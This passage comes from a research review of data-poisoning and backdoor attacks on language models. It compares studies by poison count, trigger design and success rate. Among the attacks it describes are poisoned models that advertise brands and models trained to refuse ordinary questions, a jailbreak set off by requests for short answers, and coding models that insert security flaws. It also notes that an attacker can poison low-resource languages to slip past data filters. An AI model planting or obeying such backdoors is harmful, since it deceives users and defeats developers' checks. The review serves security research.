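| Over-refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The perplexities only partly fit the efficiency argument. AutoPoison's brand mentions are much more predictable than the handmade ones, but less predictable than the original responses, which GPT-4 wrote. The perplexities also come from Vicuna-7B rather than the models under attack. Predictability isn't the only difference between the two kinds of poison, because the handmade kind inserts phrases at random, often where they make no sense. A proper test would vary the poison's predictability while keeping its meaning the same.

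Whether the handmade or AutoPoison version is harder to spot depends on the measure. For content injection, the handmade version stays closer to the originals on coherence and MAUVE because it changes only one phrase. For over-refusal, AutoPoison scores better on all three measures.

### The training runs

Shu and colleagues attacked OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, which Meta released in 2022. They fine-tuned all of each model's weights on the 52,000 examples, using the settings of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuning project. Each run made three passes through the data in batches of 128.

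Shu et al. tested poison rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, drawing the poisoned examples from the pool of 5,200 and leaving the rest of the pool clean. At 1%, a batch contained 1.3 poisoned examples on average. The main results required 48 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two attacks, two ways of writing the poison, four rates and three model sizes. They also repeated the attacks with three random draws of examples, although at 10% every draw is the same because the attack uses the whole pool.

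The test set was a separate collection of 15,011 human-written instructions. The training data was machine-generated and covered a different mix of tasks, so a successful attack meant that the behaviour had spread beyond the kind of prompt the model saw in training.

### Content injection

Each test response that mentioned the brand counted once, however often it repeated the name. Mentions increased with the poison rate for both kinds of poison, and AutoPoison had the larger effect. The paper shows the rates in charts, and its text ranks them without giving figures. Larger OPT models were more susceptible, which Shu and colleagues attribute to larger models generalising better.

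The poisoned models worked the brand, an American fast-food chain, into the substance of their answers. One generated ideas for a dinner party themed around the chain and a cologne that smelled of one of its breakfast items. Asked for Sweden's most famous companies, it listed the chain first, an answer that is fluent and on topic but false. Shu and colleagues write that users would find it hard to tell that such a model was corrupted, but they didn't test this with users, and someone familiar with Sweden might notice the error.

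Shu et al. also tried three other targets: a rare restaurant name, an invented brand and a link to an online video. The attack worked for all three. It had the largest effect with the invented brand, which is a little surprising because a model can learn an invented name only from the poisoned data. The model reproduced the link exactly and described it as a recipe, a video or an album to suit the question. An attacker could use the same method to send people to a harmful site.

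### Over-refusal

Refusals are harder to count than brand names, because a model may apologise and then answer anyway. Shu and colleagues counted only "informative" refusals, which decline the request and give a reason. To save money, they had GPT-3.5-turbo classify only the responses containing a stock phrase that appeared in every refusal in the training data, so they missed any refusal without that phrase. GPT-3.5-turbo had also written the poisoned training data, so it was classifying imitations of its own style. Shu and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and largely agreed with them, but they recommend a wider study with human graders.

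Models trained on AutoPoison's refusals learned to produce new ones. One refused to name the largest US state on the grounds that it lacked real-time information, and another refused to explain in detail how aeroplanes fly. Models trained on the handmade refusal gave fewer informative refusals as the poison rate increased. This comparison favours AutoPoison because the handmade refusal gives no specific reason, so a model that copied it perfectly would score zero.

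The 1.3-billion-parameter model learned refusal faster than both the smaller and the larger model. So the effect of size depended on the behaviour, even within one model family and one set of experiments.

### Would a developer notice?

Shu and colleagues ran the poisoned models through several standard tests and found almost no damage. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model at a poison rate of 10%, the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was 25.36% after either AutoPoison attack, compared with 25.39% for the clean model. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The clean model was already close to that level, so MMLU couldn't have detected any harm from the poisoning.

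Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *PoisonForge*. They poisoned 12 newer models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and two other benchmarks, the scores of the poisoned and original models differed by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4. Ordinary capability tests do seem to miss this kind of poisoning, which makes sense because a model has no opportunity to mention a brand in a multiple-choice exam.

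Inspecting the data might work better, at least against over-refusal. When Shu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate examples for quality, clean responses averaged 8.07, those with injected content 7.95 and the refusals 4.36. They conclude that the attack stays stealthy because clean scores also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 3. This seems to overstate how well the refusals are hidden, since they average more than one standard deviation below the clean responses. A developer who discarded the lowest-rated examples would probably remove a disproportionate share of the poisoned ones, along with some good data. The same filter would do little against brand mentions, which scored almost as high as clean responses.

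They didn't test that filter or any other defence, and they list defences as future work. Some later papers describe the study inaccurately. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes AutoPoison as evading standard defences, which the experiments can't show. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) groups AutoPoison with attacks that need a specific input to trigger them, although neither of the demonstrated attacks needs one.

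### Fewer examples and newer models

OPT was already dated in 2023, and the lowest poisoning rate in the study, 1%, still meant 520 poisoned examples. Shu and colleagues also tested two other models of about 7 billion parameters. At poisoning rates up to 5%, Llama-7B mentioned the brand about as often as the largest OPT model, while the newer Llama-2-7B did so less often. The researchers suggest that newer models may be more robust, but one model is weak evidence of a trend.

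Later studies have used newer models and far fewer examples, though none repeats the original experiment exactly. In the closest one, *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) made Google's Gemma-2-9B advertise an invented company. Sun and colleagues had models insert a chosen year, animal, place or person into creative writing. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to decline questions about a chosen group, such as lawyers or a political party.

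All three studies used LoRA for their main results but trained for very different lengths of time. The table therefore includes how many times poisoned examples were used in training, which is the number of poisoned examples multiplied by the number of passes through the data. In the 2023 study, this total was 1,560 at the lowest poisoning rate.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Passes | Encounters | Success rate |
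|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising in one task, Chaudhari and colleagues | 25 in 10,000 | 10 | 250 | 69.4% |
| Advertising across tasks, Chaudhari and colleagues | 50 in 10,000 | 10 | 500 | 69.2% on tasks the poison covered, 5.6% on others |
| Chosen content in one task, Sun and colleagues | 10 added to 1,000 | 6 | 60 | 38.8% on average |
| Refusal on chosen topics, Al Mamun and colleagues | about 200 in 10,000 | 100 | about 20,000 | 68% |

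The low number of poisoned examples in the refusal attack is a little misleading, because the model saw each one 100 times. Al Mamun and colleagues allow their attacker to train and publish the LoRA weights, so the attacker could choose the number of passes. The attacker also contributes matching examples that answer the same questions about other groups, and in return the attack is precise. At a 12% poisoning rate, the models refused 88% to 91% of questions on the chosen topics and about 2% of other questions.

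The two single-task attacks and the refusal attack are also easier than the original in one respect, because the model only has to misbehave on a particular kind of request and the attacker can concentrate all the poison there. Chaudhari et al. and Sun et al. call their attacks trigger-free because the prompt contains no special phrase, but a request for a particular task, such as writing a poem, is a trigger in the broader sense. The advertising attack across many tasks is the closest match to the 2023 experiments, and its 5.6% on unfamiliar tasks shows how much harder it is to change a model's answers across all kinds of requests with 50 examples.

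That 5.6% can grow through distillation, a common way to make a smaller model by training it on the first model's answers. Chaudhari and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-2B, and the smaller model advertised the company in 33.4% of its answers on unfamiliar tasks. They also report an increase from 69.4% to 76.9% in the single-task attack, but their three runs varied by more than that difference.

Sun and colleagues give the most detailed account of what makes such an attack work. In their most quoted result, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models with only 10 poisoned examples. That result uses the best of 16 versions of the attack for each model, in the poetry task, where the attack worked best. The average success rate across versions was 38.8% in that task, and 22.0% and 12.3% in two story-writing tasks.

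The attack's success rate averaged 57.7% when each poisoned response mentioned a fixed word five times, compared with 26.0% when it mentioned the word once. With a single mention, the rate fell as responses got longer, from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words.

Some models learned a general rule from the poisoned data rather than a specific word. In one version of the attack, each poisoned response contained a year from a given list. The ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average, most of which were not in the poisoned data. When the attack used names of famous people, the models mostly repeated two or three from the training examples, and the success rate was only 12.7%. A defender who searched the outputs for one suspicious word could miss the attack that used years.

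The training method mattered even more. In the same study, average success was 43.1% with LoRA and only 4.7% when fine-tuning changed all the weights. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the poison's effect because it lets the weights move in fewer directions. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain part of the gap. The 2023 experiments changed all the weights and still succeeded, but with at least 52 times as many poisoned examples. Chaudhari and colleagues also ran their attack with full fine-tuning and concluded that it didn't depend on LoRA. The 4.7% result is therefore not enough evidence to treat full fine-tuning as a defence.

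Other researchers have used the two behaviours to test a more powerful attacker, who trains a model and publishes it. Gloaguen and colleagues built models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. One of these models then included the advertising phrase in up to 65.3% of its responses. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), the rate reached 74.7% with models that began advertising when a user compressed them to save memory. Both results show that the behaviours are possible in newer models, but neither indicates how many poisoned examples an outsider would need.

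Newer models show little sign of resisting poisoning in general. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3-8B, from 2025, had the highest attack success rate, at 91.5%, and model size had no significant effect. Individual models do differ, but not consistently. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used poisoned preference data and a trigger phrase to try to make 22 models mention particular companies or political subjects. Mentions rose by an average of only 0.67 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B, but by 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Yet Yi-1.5-9B had an attack success rate of 77.5% in Sun and colleagues' poetry task. Results also varied by target within a single model. Llama-2-7B, which had seemed more robust in 2023, increased its mentions of a carmaker by 4 points and of a politician by 96.

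## Experiments with fixed triggers in instruction-tuning data

Shu and colleagues tried to change a model's answers to ordinary requests of every kind. An attack usually needs far fewer poisoned examples if it only has to work when a chosen phrase, instruction or topic is present. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares the two approaches on Qwen3-8B, in a setting that combines poisoning with reinforcement learning. The attack began to work at 40 to 45 poisoned examples with a trigger, but needed about 3,000 without one. The paper's tentative explanation is that an attack without a trigger has to overcome the model's usual behaviour on every input. A distinctive trigger is also rare in clean data, so few clean examples teach the model to respond to it normally.

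### One name across many tasks

Much of the later research builds on a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues, which tested whether poisoned examples in a few tasks would affect a model's behavior on others. The attacker could add between 50 and 500 examples to a much larger dataset but had no access to the victim model's weights. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5 language model on tasks from the public collection Super-NaturalInstructions, using model sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

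In the best-known attack by Wan and colleagues, a film character's name made the model classify negative texts as positive. The training data covered ten tasks, half about sentiment and half about toxic language, with about 500 examples each. They poisoned five of these tasks and tested the model on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, such as detecting threats and rating food reviews. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the name, and its accuracy on normal texts did not drop.

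The 100 poisoned examples were negative texts labelled as positive. With correctly labelled poisoned examples, the success rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400, which was still lower than with the 100 mislabelled ones. Training made ten passes through the data. After two passes, the attack with mislabelled examples succeeded only 21.4% of the time.

The result holds for newer models. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 2.5-3B, with 150 wrongly labelled examples per trigger, or 3% of the data. Success rates ranged from 89% to 99%. However, the models also gave the attacker's answer about 20% of the time for a name that was not in the poisoned data, so part of the success rate is ordinary error. Three triggers in one model worked about as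 well as each did alone, but this took three times as much poisoned data. On Llama, half of a two-word name worked 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 87% for the full name.

Wan and colleagues also tried to spoil a model's output on any task whose input contained the trigger name, using 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. In one version, the answer in each poisoned example was the name itself, and in the other it was a random word. The first version lowered test scores by 39.3 points on average and the second by 20.0. A clean model lost 8.1 points on the same kind of test, because swapping a name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. The poison itself therefore accounted for roughly 31 points of the drop in the first version and 12 in the second.

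A consistent answer is plausibly easier to learn than a random one, but the models often failed to repeat the name as the poisoned examples had trained them to. They tended to produce a single character or nothing, and their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the clean model. The attack would have looked much weaker if Wan and colleagues had counted only exact repetitions as successes.

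Spreading the poisoned examples over many tasks mattered even more than the choice of answer. With 756 poisoned examples in just two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than for the clean model. Across 18 tasks, the same number of examples lowered scores by 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run. Across 36 tasks, scores fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points. An attacker who can write hundreds of examples for only one or two tasks may therefore achieve very little outside them.

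### Poisoned instructions

An instruction-tuning example for a classification task often consists of an instruction, a text and a label. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned only the instructions. Their attacker replaces the instruction in a few examples that already have the target label. The model learns to associate the new instruction with that label, and later gives the label to any text paired with that instruction.

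"Instructions as Backdoors" poisoned 1% of each of four classification datasets, or between 32 and 77 examples per dataset, and trained for three passes through the data. On FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that can already follow instructions, the most successful attack used a plausible instruction that ChatGPT had written for each task, and it succeeded 95.4% of the time on average. The best of five older methods, which alter the input text instead of the instruction, averaged 46.0%.

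Xu and colleagues think the difference arises because these models attend more to instructions than to the text. Their results suggest that removing the original instruction also contributes. The same irrelevant sentence succeeded 21.2% of the time when inserted in the text, 35.6% when inserted in the instruction, and 65.6% when it replaced the instruction entirely, so removing the original instruction raised the rate more than moving the trigger did. Swapping one word of the instruction for a synonym succeeded only 12.4% of the time, probably because the result was too similar to the clean instruction for the model to distinguish them.

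The attack uses about 1,000 tokens by the paper's count, which includes only the instructions. Most of that text is repetition. For the film-review dataset, the poison consists of 69 copies of one 13-word sentence. The attack may require less original writing than any other in the literature.

But the attacker also needs the poisoned instruction to be in the prompt when the model is used. Someone who posts a hateful comment on a website can choose its wording but not the instruction the site gives its moderation model. The attack suits someone who writes the whole prompt or whose instruction other people copy.

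An instruction written for film reviews also worked as the trigger in the other three datasets, and models poisoned on one dataset often gave the attacker's label on 15 datasets they had not been trained on. Attacks on Llama-2-70B had success rates of 83% to 97% on three datasets. The chat version, which had already been trained on human preferences, was harder to poison, with success rates of 46% to 76%.

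### A topic as the trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tried to make a model behave as if each request on a topic came with a hidden extra instruction. If $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of requests on the topic, $p$ is the hidden instruction and $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text, the attacker wants a model $M$ such that

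$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}_t\\ \text{the response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The poisoned examples contain only requests on the topic and the slanted answers that the hidden instruction would produce. The instruction itself never appears in the training data or in the user's prompt. The attacker can add such examples to the dataset but cannot control training.

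Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 52,000 Alpaca examples that Shu and colleagues used, but replaced 520 of them with poisoned ones. They asked the model 200 new questions on each topic and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the answers. For comparison, they trained another model with 520 examples in the style of AutoPoison, which attaches the hidden instruction to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the share of negative answers.

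| Topic | Clean model | Poison on random requests | Poison on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% |

The same number of examples had a much larger effect when all of them were about the topic. The attack was also precise, with the share of negative answers rising by at most 5.3 percentage points across 27 related topics.

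The 44.5% rate was close to the maximum on this test, though well below the 92.8% that Wan and colleagues reported. The stronger OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers gave negative answers about Biden only 44.0% of the time when its prompt explicitly told it to. Many of the questions asked for plain facts or for someone's achievements, which left little room for criticism.

Poisoning much less of the data was nearly as effective. With 52 poisoned examples (0.1% of the data), 40% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples (0.05%), 26% were negative. These poisoning rates are very low, but the clean dataset mentioned Biden in only seven instructions, so the 26 poisoned examples made up about 79% of the examples about him.

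That second percentage may matter more. When Yan and colleagues kept 260 poisoned examples and added 520 clean ones about Biden, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13.0%. They found the same pattern in an attack that added a harmless extra line to Python code. With 260 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 17.1% of answers when the training data included Alpaca's 131 clean Python examples, and in 29.3% when it didn't. A poison rate for the whole dataset can therefore make a topic look better protected than it is, especially if the clean data hardly covers that topic.

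The code attack was also harder. It had almost no effect below 260 examples and reached 39.6% with 520, while the AutoPoison version never produced the line. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble finding a pattern because the line could appear anywhere in the code.

### How much the design of the trigger matters

These studies use different models and datasets, so they can't show whether one kind of trigger is better than another. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five designs under the same conditions. They mixed 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned each model for three passes. In one task, the trigger was meant to make the model recommend a particular restaurant chain. The table gives the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

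| Trigger design | 10 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word at a random position | 60.3% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| Rare word at the start | 52.1% | 66.7% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Virtual prompt injection | 54.9% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Several triggers | 52.1% | 58.5% | 86.1% | 96.7% |
| Natural phrase (AutoBackdoor) | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |

With 200 poisoned examples, the simplest trigger designs work about as well as the most elaborate, and the success rates of all five are within four percentage points of each other. An attacker who can add that many poisoned examples to such a small dataset gains almost nothing in success rate from a more elaborate trigger.

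The gap is also small with 10 examples, at less than nine points. Li and colleagues used only 50 test prompts, so a 60% success rate has a standard error of about seven points, and chance could explain the whole gap. The designs differ most with 50 examples (20 points) and 100 examples (22 points). Even there, no design is consistently better, since a rare word at a random position worked best with 50 examples and worst with 100.

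The starting rates may also be too high, because the test questions were about the kind of food the chain sells, and an unpoisoned model would probably name such a famous chain in some of its answers. The tables don't include a rate for an unpoisoned model. In a second task, where the model had to make an absurd claim about the chain, Llama's success rates were only 25% to 41% with 10 examples but at least 98% with 200.

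Qwen-2.5-7B is an exception. In that second task, attack success rates on this model with 200 poisoned examples ranged from 63% to 90%, depending on the trigger. A rare word at the start of the prompt worked best, and the natural phrase developed by Li and colleagues worked worst. They write that with 100 examples their phrase beat two of the other triggers on Qwen, but their table shows it behind both. Trigger design can therefore still matter at high counts, but the Qwen results don't show an advantage for the more sophisticated triggers.

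The natural phrase did make the poisoned examples look less suspicious. GPT-4 gave them the best possible rating on this measure and rated both rare-word designs much lower. For an attacker who already has enough poisoned examples, the main benefit of a carefully designed trigger is therefore a better chance of passing inspection.

This seems to conflict with the results of Xu and colleagues, whose designs ranged from 12% to 95% at a similar poison rate. The labels probably explain the difference. Xu and colleagues used only correct labels, so the model could learn them from the text and ignore the trigger unless it was very distinctive. Li and colleagues used responses that made little sense without the trigger, so learning the trigger helped the model predict them, whatever the trigger looked like. The gap that Wan and colleagues found between correct and incorrect labels fits this explanation.

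### Tasks in place of triggers

Sun and colleagues used a request for a certain kind of writing as the trigger instead of a set phrase. After fine-tuning on 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, 12 models included the attacker's chosen content in an average of 38.8% of poems. The poisoned examples totaled about 3,000 tokens, and the clean ones came from 20 other tasks. The attacker could add examples but couldn't change the training method or the order of the data.

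The attacker's content rarely appeared outside the target task. On 50 unrelated tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, and in at most 6.6% for any one model and version of the attack.

However, the clean data contained no examples of the target task, so every poem in the training data was poisoned. Yan and colleagues' results from adding clean examples suggest that ordinary poems would weaken the attack, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. Ten poisoned examples may be enough when the dataset has no other examples of the task, but too few when it has many.

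Sun and colleagues found that consistency makes the poison more effective. In one test on Qwen-2-7B, each poisoned response was about 1,000 words long and mentioned a certain year once. The attack succeeded 13.2% of the time when the year could appear anywhere in the response, and 45.6% of the time when it was always in the first fifth. They conclude that long responses dilute the poison and that its position determines how much. But always placing the year in the last fifth also raised the rate, to 32.2%, so a predictable position seems to help wherever it is. This would explain why the Python line, which had no fixed place, was hard to learn.

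Attack success also depended on how the developer trained the model. In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues trained the models to predict only the responses. When they trained three of the models to predict the instructions too, the average success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The rate fell from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B. An attacker who contributes data to someone else's project would not know which setting the developer would use.

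### Comparing the experiments

The table brings together the main results, with encounters counted as in the previous section.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Encounters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, wrong labels, Wan and colleagues | 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 92.8% |
| Name, correct labels, Wan and colleagues | 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 55.6% |
| Name, newer models, Sivapiromrat and colleagues | 150 | 3% | 1,500 | 89–99% |
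| Instruction, Xu and colleagues | 32–77 | 1% | 96–231 | 88–99% |
| Topic, Yan and colleagues | 52 | 0.1% | 156 | 40% |
| Five designs on Llama, Li and colleagues | 10 | 1% | 30 | 52–61% |
| Task, Sun and colleagues | 10 | 1% | 60 | 38.8% |

The attacks can't be ranked by these success rates, because success means a wrong label in the first four rows, a negative opinion in the fifth, and a particular name or word in the last two. The baselines also differ. In Yan and colleagues' test, clean models never gave negative answers about Biden, but the models that Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested gave the attacker's label about a fifth of the time without a trigger. Xu and colleagues report no such baseline, and several of their weakest attacks scored about 35% on hate speech, which may be little more than the model's normal error rate.

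The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two incompatible ways of calculating attack success. For classification, it measures success only on texts that the model labels correctly without the trigger, which excludes ordinary errors. For safety tests, it counts any response to a harmful request other than a refusal as a success, so a clean model that seldom refuses would also score highly. The survey's own benchmark runs AutoPoison, virtual prompt injection and a third attack on the same base models, but at different poison rates (10%, 1% and 4.5%), so the results can't show which attack needs the least poison.

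The evidence also comes from a narrow range of data. Three of the six studies in the table drew their tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, two used Alpaca, and Xu and colleagues trained on one classification dataset at a time. Some of the training sets had only about 1,000 examples. A company's fine-tuning data may be far larger and cover popular topics and tasks much more thoroughly. These experiments provide little evidence of how many poisoned examples an attacker would need in such a dataset.

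Most of these researchers also didn't search for the most effective poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues scored candidates before choosing them, which worked worse than random choice on their sentiment tasks but better on the toxicity tasks. Which examples are used can matter a great deal. When Sun and colleagues repeated one version of their attack with three different draws of data, the success rate averaged 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. An attacker who could try several sets and keep the best would probably do better than the averages in the table.

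## He et al. 2024 and related experiments: effects beyond the poisoned examples

Most of the experiments so far tested a model with the same trigger that its poisoned examples contained. Two papers from 2024 examine how far an attack can spread beyond those examples. Researchers cite both as "He et al. 2024". They use the same citation for a third paper, by Luxi He and colleagues, about which harmless-looking examples most weaken a model's safety training. Readers need the first authors' full names to tell the three papers apart.

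In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, Jiaming He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a user asks for a certain kind of output, such as a short answer. In *TUBA*, Xuanli He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned training data in one or two languages and measured the effect in others. Both attacks are efficient mainly because each poisoned example can affect many unpoisoned inputs.

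### A request for a short answer as the trigger

Jiaming He and colleagues first released their paper as *Talk Too Much*, and AAAI published it under its present title in 2025. Their trigger is a "generation condition", an instruction about the form of the answer. In the main experiments, it is a limit on length. Ordinary users supply this trigger themselves when they ask for short answers, partly because companies charge for each token. But they phrase these requests in many ways, and the attack has to work for all of them.

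The attacker can add examples to a fine-tuning set but can't see the model or control its training. The attack framework, BrieFool, selects a varied set of wordings of the condition, has a language model write the poisoned responses, and keeps the pairs in which the response best fits the instruction. The paper calls this process "efficient" because it replaces writing by hand and is meant to get a large effect from few examples. The experiments vary the poison rate, which tests whether a few examples are enough, but they don't measure the effort of producing those examples.

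The main attack was meant to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The training set had 2,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset, and the tests used 200 wordings of the condition. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model accepted. The last column gives the result for the better of two earlier fixed-trigger attacks.

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples (approx.) | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Best earlier attack, GPT-3.5-turbo |
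|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 15.4% | 8.2% | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 20 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 59.8% | 22.5% |
| 3% | 60 | 85.3% | 75.3% | 91.8% | 39.6% |
| 5% | 100 | 92.9% | 84.2% | 94.0% | 45.3% |
| 10% | 200 | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.8% | 53.3% |

The abstract reports only the 94.3% attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo, which took about 200 poisoned examples. About 100 worked almost as well and did less damage to the model's general performance. Its MMLU score fell from 72.6% to 71.5% at a poison rate of 5%, and to 69.1% at 10%. With only 10 poisoned examples, the attack mostly failed.

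The comparison with earlier attacks probably favours the new one. The earlier attacks were each designed around one fixed phrase, but Jiaming He and colleagues judge them by how well they work across many wordings. That is a fair test of how broadly an attack works, but it gives little information about how well the older attacks work with the phrase they were designed for.

The attack also worked with other conditions, including a set number of sentences, an answer in French and the active voice. At a poison rate of 5%, the answers mostly averaged above 4 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. A second version made models worse at mathematical reasoning and writing when the condition was present, with a larger effect on reasoning.

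Without the length limit, models trained on up to 5% poisoned data accepted fewer than 4% of harmful requests. This measures clean accuracy, but not what happens when a user asks for something similar to the trigger, such as simpler language. If similar requests also activate the backdoor, ordinary users would set it off more often, and the developer would be more likely to notice. All of these results come from one team and three models, the newest from 2024.

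*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) provides some evidence that variety in the training examples widens a trigger's reach. It describes coding models that insert security flaws when their context suggests that other AI agents are working on the same project. The researchers tested the models on five kinds of clue that they had kept out of training. A model trained on a broad range of other clues inserted flaws in 97.6% of the tests according to one automatic check and 66% according to another, while a model trained on a narrow range reached 18.5%. However, the broad training set was also larger, so either its variety or its size could explain the gap. The broad result held up when they repeated the training with a new random seed and with a different base model.

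### Poison in one language, effects in others

Xuanli He and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages, six European and six Asian. They poisoned 1,000 examples in one language, which was 20% of that language's examples and 1.7% of the whole set, and trained for three passes. The trigger was a short sentence at the end of the instruction. They translated it into the language of each test, so the training data contained the trigger only in another language.

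The experiments used three target behaviours: a fixed hateful sentence, a refusal, and a mention of an airline. With the hateful sentence, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in whichever language was poisoned, but it spread to other languages mainly when the poisoned language was Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese. Poisoning the Chinese examples, for instance, led to success rates above 50% in English and Vietnamese.

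Poisoning two languages worked much better. With poison in Portuguese and Vietnamese, the success rate averaged 71.3% across the 12 languages and exceeded 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. That average includes the two poisoned languages, so if both were close to 100%, the other ten averaged about 66%, and the weakest five of those averaged only about 33%. With poison in Spanish and Indonesian, the mean was 61.6% and the standard deviation was 43.9 points, which is only possible if most languages were near 0% or near 100%.

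Poisoning the same pair of languages made BLOOM mention the airline more than 95% of the time in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese. Refusals written in English spread to six other languages at rates above 80%. Refusals in the user's own language were harder to transfer, because the model had to recognise a translated trigger and write a new kind of answer in that language. Their rate exceeded 85% in four languages that the attacker hadn't poisoned.

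Overall, transfer was weakest to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Xuanli He and colleagues attribute this to BLOOM's pretraining data, which did not include those languages. That explanation seems reasonable for most of them, but it doesn't fit Russian well, since two of the attacks succeeded in Russian more than 80% of the time.

The best-known results come from OpenAI's models, in a setting that was easier for the attacker. The fine-tuning set contained only one language, so the 1,000 poisoned examples made up 20% of it instead of 1.7%. The attack made the models refuse in the user's language. When the poisoned examples were in French, the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo had success rates above 95% in European languages and above 80% in most Asian languages, with Thai the exception. On GPT-4o, the success rate across the 12 languages averaged 99.5% with French examples and 99.7% with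 Chinese ones. Triggers that are harder to spot, such as a politician's name or the topic of sport, also worked almost every time.

Xuanli He and colleagues also report an average of 99% across 26 languages for GPT-4o. In that test, the instruction and the trigger were always in the poisoned language, and only the requested answer was in a different language. This shows that the refusal carries over to many output languages, but not that a translated trigger works in all 26.

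They conclude that transfer becomes a greater risk as models get better at relating languages to one another. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025) suggests that this is not a general rule. Beniwal and colleagues poisoned 3.3% of the data for a task in which models rate how toxic a text is, using the same rare word as the trigger in all six languages. Their averages mix the poisoned language with the others, so the table separates the two, using the rates they give for each pair of languages.

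| Model | Reported average | Poisoned language | Other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 71.6% | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya-8B | 13.5% | 74.8% | 1.2% |

In Aya, a model built for multilingual use, the backdoor barely spread beyond the language it was trained in. Even in Gemma, poisoning the Hindi data had almost no effect on the other five languages. The two studies differ in task, trigger and models, so this is not a failed replication. But the near-perfect results for GPT-4o don't hold for multilingual models in general, and a developer can only find out whether a backdoor spreads across languages in a particular model by testing that model.

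The cross-lingual attack uses 1,000 or 2,000 poisoned examples, which makes it one of the less efficient attacks by poison count. Its advantage is that the attacker can choose which languages to poison. Xuanli He and colleagues point out that existing filters work less well for languages with little data, so an attacker could poison the data in those languages and still affect users of languages that the developer checks carefully.

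### Behaviour that no single example shows

In all of these attacks, the training data contains the target behaviour, and a reader who knows the language can see it. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) showed that the data doesn't need to contain the target behaviour. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on narrow sets of examples changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects. After three passes through 208 examples that used nineteenth-century names for birds, the model often answered as if it were living in that century. When asked how many states the US has, it said 38. Training on another set, in which the model named only Israeli dishes, led to partisan answers on political questions.

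The experiment closest to an attack used 90 questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer. Each answer is harmless and would fit many people, but together the answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. All 90 prompts shared an unusual formatting instruction, and about 3,000 ordinary examples without it made up the other 97% of the data. The trained model took on Hitler's persona when a prompt had that formatting and behaved normally otherwise. The formatting is a conventional trigger that appears in the data, but the model had to infer the persona.

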